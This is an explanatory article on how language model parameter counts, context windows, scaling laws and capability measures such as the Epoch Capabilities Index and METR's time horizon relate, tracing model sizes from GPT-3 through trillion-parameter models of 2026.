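# Parameter counts and context windows since 2021, and what they say about AI capability

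## What parameters, context windows and capability measures are

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece. People usually describe its size with two figures. The parameter count is the number of learned values in the model, and the context window is the largest amount of text it accepts in one request. Developers advertise both, and readers tend to treat both as signs of how much a model can do. Whether readers are right depends on what the figures count and how one measures capability.

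### From a window of text to the next token

A parameter, or weight, is one of the learned numbers that make up a neural network. Training repeatedly adjusts all of them to make the network's predictions slightly better, and afterwards they stay fixed. OpenAI's GPT-3, presented in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), has 175 billion parameters.

A model receives text as tokens. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several, so a token averages about three quarters of an English word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a dataset of 16.2 billion words of web text, which came to 22.9 billion tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 distinct tokens.

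Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. The model first looks up a vector for each token in the text, which in GPT-3 is a list of 12,288 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier positions to each vector, so the vector for "bank" is different after "river" than after "loan". A feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. Software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process.

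Almost all the parameters are in the layers. Kaplan and colleagues give the number of parameters in the layers as roughly 12 × layers × (vector length)², which for GPT-3 is 12 × 96 × 12,288², or 174 billion. The lookup table adds only about 0.6 billion.

The context window is the largest number of tokens the model accepts in one request, and some developers count the model's own output towards it. GPT-3's window was 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words. Text outside the window can affect the answer only through what the model learned from it in training. Adding text to the window can change the model's behaviour a good deal without changing its parameters. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored 76.2% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, with no examples in the window and 86.4% with some solved examples.

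### What a parameter costs

In a dense model, meaning one that uses every parameter for every token, the arithmetic fits on the back of an envelope. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with N parameters therefore performs about 2N operations for every token it processes. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter ought to change and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. That makes 6N per token, and for a training text of D tokens:

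training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10²³ because they use the exact parameter count, 174.6 billion. Running the finished model takes 2 × 175 billion = 350 billion FLOP per token, or 3.5 × 10¹⁴ for an answer of 1,000 tokens. OpenAI could have generated 900 billion tokens with the compute it used for training.

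Both rules leave out the compute used to compare positions in the attention step, which grows with the amount of text in the window. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, this adds less than 2% to GPT-3's compute per token at its full 2,048 tokens, but it can't safely be ignored for windows hundreds of times longer.

Under the training rule, a developer can use the same budget to train a large model briefly or a small model for longer, and N alone does not show which they chose.

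### Three places to add capability

The 6ND rule applies to *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. During this stage the model picks up grammar, facts and much of its general skill, and the developer fixes the parameter count, N.

*Post-training* covers everything done to the weights after pretraining. It changes their values but not their number. Part of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scorer marks the answers, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that mathematics and programming suit this method because software can check the answers automatically.

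Users and developers can also increase *inference compute*, the arithmetic done to run a trained model. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook with later additions, describes several ways to do this, such as prompting a model to write out intermediate steps or sampling several lines of reasoning for one question. All of them can raise accuracy. By the 2N rule, a model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses twenty times as much compute per question as the same model writing 1,000, although its parameter count is unchanged.

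### Loss, perplexity and the rise of size as a proxy

The *pretraining loss* measures how well a model predicts unseen text, and lower is better. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives the true next token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 at three successive positions. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the loss is 1.39. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, which is 4 in this example. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper text, where the best earlier result under the same conditions was 35.8. Such figures are comparable only between models tested on the same text, and differences in how models split that text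 into tokens can also distort the comparison.

Kaplan and colleagues made parameter count look like a measure of progress. They trained transformers ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding the embedding table, and found that loss followed a power law. When training data was not the bottleneck, loss was proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters reduced loss by about 5%. Varying the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed loss only slightly, which suggested that a model could be described mostly by its parameter count.

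The curve is shallow, though, and an exponent of 0.076, taken at face value, means that halving the loss would require about 9,000 times as many parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats laws of this kind as local empirical fits whose slope can differ between experimental settings. Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using ten times the compute to train a model about five times larger on less than twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the building of very large models such as GPT-3 to this advice, which later work on a model called Chinchilla corrected.

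People were already starting to compare models by parameter count when GPT-3 appeared. Brown and colleagues introduce it with a list of earlier models by size (100 million parameters, 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and 17 billion) and remark that each increase had brought improvements. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that several participants at a workshop on GPT-3 expected the gains to continue in much larger models. Parameter count caught on partly because it was a single number that anyone could compare, and developers in those years generally published it.

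The scaling law relates a model's size to its loss, however, while most people want a model for tasks such as fixing a program or answering a question. Measuring how well it does those tasks requires a different method.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The usual test of a model is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score. A benchmark can't distinguish between models that all score near zero or all score near 100%, and models improve so fast that a new benchmark often goes from too hard to too easy within a few years. No single benchmark can distinguish the models of 2021 from one another and also do so for those of 2026.

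The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, joins many benchmarks into one scale, 41 of them in Epoch AI's current description. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which they borrowed in spirit from item response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has one unknown number, its capability. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty and a slope, and the three together predict a score:

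expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the recorded scores. This is possible because the tests have some models in common. If models A and B both took an easy test, and B and C both took a hard one, B's results show how much harder the second test is, so A and C can be placed on the same scale even though they have no test in common.

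The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models whose capability is near its difficulty. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4 on the index) with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As capability goes from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same progress looks more than twice as large on ARC-AGI, which is a good reason not to judge it from either benchmark alone.

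The units are arbitrary and set by Epoch AI, which fixes Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so models can be compared by the difference between their scores but not by the ratio. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number captures everything a model can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its capability score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Two models with equal ECI scores can still perform quite differently on a particular task.

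### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in units of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. A task's length is the average time (geometric mean) taken by the people who succeeded, though the researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes three seconds. Working out from examples how to convert a data file, and writing a program to do it, takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a trading simulation with custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours.

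Each model then tried each task about eight times. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to that decline, plotting success against the logarithm of the time humans take. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It was two seconds for GPT-2 and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025.

As *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) stresses, the time horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long a model can work unattended. The model may need far less time. A 50% success rate does not make a model reliable, and Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than at 50%. The horizon also depends heavily on which humans are timed. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

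The time-horizon method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbed again. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This weakens the case for treating equal multiples as equal steps in ability, but a longer horizon is still a sign of a more capable model.

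The ECI has broader coverage than the horizon, which draws almost entirely on software work, but the horizon's unit is easier to picture than the ECI's abstract one. The two measures agree fairly well. When Ho and colleagues used their capability scores to predict the logarithm of METR's horizons, the scores accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85).

### How a proxy fails

A proxy is a quantity that people track because the one they care about is harder to observe. A proxy for capability is weak to the extent that either can change without the other. Context window size can be a weak proxy because a developer can increase the number of tokens a model accepts without making the model any better at using them.

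Parameter count was a poor guide to capability across developers in 2023. In September, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-180B, with 180 billion parameters, and the French company Mistral AI released Mistral 7B, with about 7 billion. Epoch AI's data gives them ECI scores of 111.7 and 111.8, so Falcon had about 25 times the parameters but no visible difference in capability. Seven months earlier, Meta had released LLaMA-7B, which is about the same size as Mistral 7B but scores 96. The estimates for such old models are rough, with 90% intervals that span 12 points or more, but the intervals for the two 7-billion-parameter models do not quite overlap. Parameter count tracks capability much better within one model family. Meta released LLaMA in four sizes on the same day, and the versions with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters score 96, 100, 107 and 110 respectively.

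## How parameter counts changed from 2021 to 2026

The largest language models grew about tenfold between 2020 and early 2023. Leading models then became several times smaller before growing again in 2025 and 2026. Part of this record relies on outside estimates, because the companies with the most capable models stopped publishing parameter counts in 2023.

In the table, the total count includes every parameter in a model, and the active count includes only those the model uses for any one token. The two are equal in a dense model. "Disclosed" means the developer gave the figure, and "estimated" means an outsider inferred it.

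| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | disclosed |
| Switch Transformer (Google) | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | – | disclosed |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft, Nvidia) | October 2021 | 530 billion | 530 billion | disclosed |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | 280 billion | 280 billion | disclosed |
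| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 540 billion | 540 billion | disclosed |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 1.8 trillion | – | estimated |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | about 200 billion | – | estimated |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | about 400 billion | – | estimated |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | disclosed |
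| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | – | – | undisclosed |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | about 1.6 trillion | – | disclosed |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | July 2026 | 1.5 trillion | – | disclosed, weights closed |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | disclosed |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | July 2026 (preview) | 2.4 trillion | – | disclosed |
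| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | disclosed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | October 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | disclosed |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | disclosed |

### Growth up to GPT-4

GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as the largest earlier model that Brown and colleagues listed. Over the next two years, other laboratories matched and then passed it. Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG with 530 billion parameters, DeepMind trained Gopher with 280 billion, and Google reached 540 billion with PaLM in April 2022. All of these models were dense, and PaLM, the largest, was about three times the size of GPT-3.

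Google's Switch Transformer had already reached 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021. Many of its layers contain a large set of sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only one expert per layer. It therefore has three times as many parameters as PaLM but does far less arithmetic per token. Anyone plotting the trend in model size for that period has to decide whether to include Switch Transformer.

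*Machine learning model sizes and the parameter gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) covers 237 notable machine learning systems going back to the 1950s. Model size grew by a factor of about ten million up to 2018 and by another factor of about 10,000 in the next four years, with language models growing fastest. From 2020 onwards there were many models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and a fair number with more than 70 billion, but very few in between.

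They offered two explanations for this parameter gap. The first is that beyond about 20 billion parameters, developers have to split a model across chips differently, so a mid-sized model may be worse value than either a smaller or a much larger one. The second is that researchers tend to build the cheapest model that will beat the existing ones. Because GPT-3 was an order of magnitude larger than its predecessors, teams competing with it needed a model above the gap, and everyone else could stay below it.

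Later events fit the competitive explanation somewhat better. In February 2023, seven months after Villalobos and colleagues published, Meta released LLaMA, which included models with 33 and 65 billion parameters, both inside the gap. Meta evidently found such models worth training once it had a reason to want them. That doesn't rule out the engineering explanation, because splitting a model across chips may have become easier by then.

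The gap also affects estimates of how fast models grew. Villalobos and colleagues got a doubling time of 4.0 months when they fitted one trend line to the systems from 2018 to 2022. When they split the sample at the gap, the 102 smaller systems doubled in size every 8.0 months, and the 27 larger ones showed no growth (−0.1 orders of magnitude a year, with an interval from −0.4 to 0.2). Much of the fast growth in the single trend line came from a cluster of very large models appearing at once.

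OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) puts it at 1.8 trillion parameters, ten times the size of GPT-3. The figure is widely repeated, but OpenAI has not confirmed it, and Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, does not explain how he derived it. It deserves some caution, particularly because his estimates for later models are based on it.

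### Smaller models in 2023 and 2024

Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. If he was right, OpenAI's main model had shrunk to roughly a ninth of GPT-4's size in little more than a year, while becoming more capable. He estimated that models would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by December 2024 if the trend from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had continued.

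Open-weight models, whose sizes are public, show that a developer could beat GPT-4 with a much smaller model. Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B, with 123 billion and 70 billion parameters, were the best open-weight models of late 2024 on a quality index that the firm Artificial Analysis computes from many benchmarks. Both did better overall than the original GPT-4. Even Llama 3.1 405B, among the largest models of the time, was less than a quarter of GPT-4's supposed size. Erdil's main reason for thinking that the closed laboratories had also beaten GPT-4 with smaller models is that they suddenly had an enormous number of users to serve, which made it more economical to train small models for longer.

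### Estimating size from speed and price

Outsiders cannot count a closed model's parameters, so Erdil's method estimates the number from the model's output speed and price, which they can observe.

Speed is evidence of a model's size because the chips must read the parameters from memory each time the model produces a token. As a rough example, an Nvidia H200 chip can read about 4.8 terabytes a second. If each parameter takes one byte, sixteen of these chips could read 1.8 trillion parameters at most 43 times a second, and 200 billion parameters at most 384 times. Real systems are slower because the chips also have to exchange results, while a model with experts does not need every parameter for every token. Still, the smaller model has a much higher maximum speed.

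Erdil looked only at short requests, where the length of the text adds little to the processing required. OpenAI was serving the November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second per user, compared with at most about 55 for its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo.

Falling prices also suggested that models were getting smaller. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. These prices include a markup that OpenAI does not publish, so they don't directly measure what the models cost to run.

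Erdil then estimated the cost of serving, assuming that an H200 is worth $3 an hour. At GPT-4o's price, a chip must produce 300,000 tokens an hour, or about 83 a second, to cover that cost, and more if OpenAI makes a profit. A server's chips can reach this rate by handling many users together, because the server reads the parameters once for the whole group. But each user's text arrives more slowly as the group grows. Every model therefore has a curve of speed against cost per token, and a smaller model is faster at the same cost. Erdil used an internal Epoch AI model of serving costs to draw this curve for GPT-4 and for hypothetical versions of GPT-4 scaled down to various sizes.

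Finally, Erdil looked for the version that could comfortably deliver more than 100 tokens a second for less than $10 per million tokens. It was about an eighth the size of GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters, or 225 billion. He rounded this to 200 billion and said he could easily be off by a factor of two, which gives a range of 100 to 400 billion.

His figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less certain. Anthropic served it at about 60 tokens a second for $15 per million, and Erdil thought a very well optimised system might just break even serving the original GPT-4 at that speed and price. Anthropic presumably charges well above its costs, so Sonnet had to be significantly smaller than GPT-4. It also hardly slowed down when given 100,000 tokens of text. He settled on 400 billion parameters as a reasonable guess. Both figures are too uncertain to conclude that Sonnet was the larger model, although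 its lower speed and higher price suggest it was.

The method has weaknesses besides the unknown markup. Erdil measured everything relative to GPT-4, so if GPT-4 had 1.2 trillion parameters rather than 1.8 trillion, his estimate for GPT-4o would fall by a third. Developers can also speed up a model without shrinking it, for example by having a small model draft several tokens that the large one checks in a single pass. Most of these problems would not change his broad conclusion that the leading models had become several times smaller, because speeds and prices changed so much and the open-weight models had shrunk similarly.

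Price and speed are unreliable guides to the size of later models, though. Mistral AI's documentation page *Mistral Large 4* lists output at $4.18 per million tokens, reduced to $2.09. The model has five times the parameters Erdil estimated for GPT-4o but costs less than half as much, partly because it uses only 49 billion of them per token. EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026) describes a fast mode on Amazon's own chips for a model with 1.1 trillion parameters. In 2024, 2,200 tokens a second would have suggested a tiny model.

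### The end of disclosure

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, citing competition and safety as reasons. Two months later, Google also withheld the size of PaLM 2, though it had published the size of the original PaLM a year earlier. Anthropic has not published a parameter count for its commercial Claude models. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it called the model its largest yet but did not give a parameter count.

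Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters, but for closed models the public has only estimates and executives' remarks. Chang (2026) reports in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable "are estimated to have trillions of parameters" but does not say who made the estimate. Chang also calls parameters "a primary measure of an AI's capabilities", but readers would have difficulty relying on that measure because the makers of the most capable models won't disclose their parameter counts.

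Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, does announce sizes, but its figures are hard to reconcile. According to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the base of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which implies 3 trillion for the older models. But Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) reports that xAI described a new 1.5-trillion-parameter model, V9-Medium, as about three times the size of the one then in production, which implies only about 500 billion. Both statements could be true if xAI had meanwhile switched its users to a much smaller model, as OpenAI apparently did after GPT-4, but nobody outside the company can check.

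The 1.5-trillion-parameter base reached the public as Grok 4.5 in July 2026, but the larger models have not been released. Musk said in April 2026 that xAI's Colossus II data centre was training seven models at once, including one of 6 trillion parameters and one of 10 trillion. Grok 5 was due in the first quarter of 2026, but 新智元 reported in early December that it still had not appeared. In November, Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The 6 and 10 trillion figures are best left out of records of model sizes until models of those sizes appear.

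Up to 2022, the largest disclosed model usually came from one of the leading laboratories. Since then, it has mostly come from developers who publish their weights, many of them Chinese, and those models are not the most capable. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is the largest open-weight model to date, but the company acknowledges in its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The public does not know whether those two models are larger or smaller than K3.

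Developers who publish weights may still withhold other figures. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, 腾讯科技's explanation of how Moonshot trained K3, notes that the company has not said how many tokens or chips it used. Without the token count, nobody can use the 6ND rule to work out K3's training compute from its published size.

### The trillion-parameter models of 2025 and 2026

The return to growth is easiest to follow among Chinese developers. DeepSeek released V3, with 671 billion parameters, two weeks after Erdil's article appeared. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, reached 1 trillion with Kimi K2 in July 2025, and Alibaba passed that size in September with a preview of Qwen-3-Max. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports in a later revision that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, still had 1 trillion parameters and used 32 billion of them per token.

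DeepSeek-V4 became the largest open model in late April 2026, with about 1.6 trillion parameters. Moonshot overtook it on 16 July by announcing Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion. Three days later, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion. Moonshot says its models were the largest open models for nine of the preceding twelve months, and DeepSeek-V4 led for the rest.

According to 腾讯科技, Moonshot raised the number of experts from 384 in K2 to 896 in K3 and doubled the number that each token passes through, from 8 to 16. It also increased the number of layers from 61 to 93. The total parameter count rose by a factor of 2.8 and the active count by a little more than 3, so K3 does over three times as much arithmetic per token as K2. K3 is free to download but awkward to run, because its weights take up 5.56 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Storing them alone would fill about 70 graphics chips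 with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

Western companies joined in towards the end of 2026. Mistral AI, based in Paris, previewed the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 on 6 October. The company trained it from scratch in roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own data centres, according to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. A model of that size was now within reach of a mid-sized developer. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house.

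Moonshot AI's latest flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 24 October and did not raise the record for parameter count. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more post-training compute. The model is the same size as K3, but its score on the company's own test of long programming jobs rose from 55.95% to 61.2%.

Amazon's launch material allows a rough comparison of three of these models. Amazon (2026) quotes scores from an independently run leaderboard for AutomationBench-AA, a test of professional work:

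| Model | Total parameters | AutomationBench-AA |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 73.3 |
| Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 70.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 57.8 |

The models rank in the same order by score as by size, but the gaps in score are not proportional to the gaps in size. K3.1 Pro is two and a half times as large as Ergo and scores 3.3 points higher, while Ergo is only about 5% larger than Mistral Large 4 and scores 12.2 points higher. Ergo even beat K3.1 Pro, 65.4 to 58.6, on a set of software tasks that Amazon drew from its own business and kept out of training. A company's private test of its own model deserves less weight than an outside leaderboard, but both results suggest that who developed the model mattered more here than a large difference in size.

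### Why Moonshot went larger

In a statement quoted in Xinhua's *Chinese company releases world's largest open-source AI model* (2026), Moonshot said it built K3 at this scale because "more parameters mean a higher ceiling for its capabilities." It added that a larger model can perform more intelligently.

If parameter count sets a ceiling on capability, a large model may still perform poorly when its developer trains it badly, but a small one will stop improving sooner. K3.1 Pro is consistent with this, since Moonshot got further gains from the same 2.8 trillion parameters three months later. Testing this properly would require training a smaller model with the same data and post-training to see whether it levelled off earlier.

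K3's improvement over K2 doesn't show how much size helped, because Moonshot AI changed so much else at the same time. The company credits the new architecture and better data and training methods with making K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. Some of the apparent benefit of size must come from those changes.

Size is also good publicity, which gives developers a second motive for a high parameter count, in addition to the technical reason. Moonshot calls K3 the first open "3T-class" model, rounding up from 2.8 trillion parameters, and Reuters put the record in its headline, *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026). Mistral's executives told Franzen that the code name of their model, "Le Chonk", was a nod to followers who had been urging the company to build something massive.

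### How fast the largest models grew

The annual growth of the largest disclosed model depends on a start point and an end point:

annual growth factor = (size at end / size at start)^(1 / years between them)

The parameter count rose 16-fold in 6.1 years, from GPT-3 in May 2020 to Kimi K3 in July 2026. It grew about 57% a year, doubling every 18 months.

Growth is much faster when measured from the low point of 2024. Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, and K3, two years later, is 6.9 times as large. That is growth of about 160% a year, or a doubling roughly every nine months. Five more years of growth from K3 would produce a model of about 27 trillion parameters at the slower rate and more than 300 trillion at the faster one.

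Growth is slower when measured from Switch Transformer, which already had 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021. From then to K3 in July 2026, parameter counts grew by only 11% a year. Starting from GPT-4 in March 2023 gives 14% a year, if the estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters is right.

Unlike total parameter counts, active parameter counts show no upward trend to extrapolate. GPT-3 used 175 billion parameters for each token and PaLM used 540 billion, but K3 uses 104 billion, about 40% fewer than GPT-3.

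## How training length, expert routing and number precision change what a parameter count means

In 2022, DeepMind trained a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters on more than four times as much text. The two models took about the same compute, and the smaller one did better on nearly every test. A parameter count can't explain that result because it leaves out how long the developer trained the model. It also leaves out how many parameters the model uses for each token and how many bits each parameter takes up.

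### Training length and the Chinchilla formula

DeepMind called the smaller model Chinchilla. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how to divide a fixed training budget between parameters and tokens. They trained over 400 models, most of them with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the losses:

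L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can always predict a writer's next word. The second term is the loss added by the limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by the limited number of training tokens.

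Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94. Having a quarter of Gopher's parameters raised Chinchilla's predicted loss by 0.03, and training on more text lowered it by 0.09.

The table applies the same formula to other models. The last row describes a hypothetical model with about the same training compute as Llama 3 8B.

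| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.259 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
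| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 0.175 | 0.084 | 1.95 |
| Hypothetical | 77 billion | 1.55 trillion | 20 | 0.081 | 0.159 | 1.93 |

These predictions apply to models trained on DeepMind's text with DeepMind's methods, so they would not match the losses other developers measured. They do show how little developers gained by building larger models in 2020 and 2021. Megatron-Turing NLG had three times as many parameters as GPT-3, but the formula predicts a loss only 0.01 lower. Even an infinitely large model would have had a loss of 1.94 after training on 300 billion tokens, no better than Chinchilla's.

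The benchmark results agreed with the formula. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Model size and training length may not explain the whole gain, because DeepMind also changed the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, and found that the new one helped. Hoffmann and colleagues also warn that Chinchilla's training text, four times as long as Gopher's, was more likely to include some of the test passages.

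Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to put most of any extra compute into parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the difference between this advice and their own to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, which improves the loss. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for every run and took some of their measurements partway through, before the rate had come down. This made short training runs look less effective than they could be. Kaplan and colleagues also used mostly very small models, many with under 100 million parameters.

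Hoffmann and colleagues matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run and found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. They estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters would be the best use of a compute budget only if that budget was over 200 times Gopher's, enough to train it on 21 trillion tokens.

The constants in the formula were slightly wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart by reading each loss off the colour of its dot. They found that the original formula fitted these points badly. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, and their fitting software had stopped too early, which they later confirmed. The corrected formula is:

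L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The corrected formula predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla still ranks ahead, but the gap is about half as wide as before. The corrected constants also imply an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches DeepMind's other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The original constants implied about 70.

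*Skaling* (2026) proposes a version of the formula in which the size and data penalties interact. On one large collection of training runs, this version roughly halved the prediction error within the range of the data, but its error in the furthest extrapolation was nearly as large as Chinchilla's.

### Training small models for longer

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget but, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, is not optimal for anything else. A developer who expects to use a model heavily may prefer to train a smaller one at a much higher ratio, which is called overtraining.

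Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, this took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train a model of about 77 billion parameters on 1.55 trillion tokens. The published Chinchilla constants predict a loss of 1.95 for the small model and 1.93 for the large one. But by the 2N rule, the small model needs 16 billion FLOP to process each token, about a tenth of the 154 billion the large one needs.

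The corrected constants predict a loss of 2.02 for Llama 3 8B and 1.97 for the 77-billion-parameter model. This gap of about 0.05 is nearly three times as wide as the one under the original constants, which makes the smaller model a less attractive choice.

Whether overtraining reduces total compute depends on how many tokens the model will process in its lifetime. On the published constants, a model with 60 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion training tokens would match Llama 3 8B's loss. Training that model would take 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 2.9 × 10²³ less than Llama 3 8B took. Llama 3 8B then uses 2 × (60 − 8) billion = 104 billion fewer FLOP on every token it processes, so it makes up the difference after about 2.8 trillion tokens. On the corrected constants, a model with 33 billion parameters and 660 billion training tokens would match the same loss, and the break-even point rises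 to about 12 trillion tokens. At ten billion tokens a day, Llama 3 8B would break even in about nine months on the published constants and a little over three years on the corrected ones.

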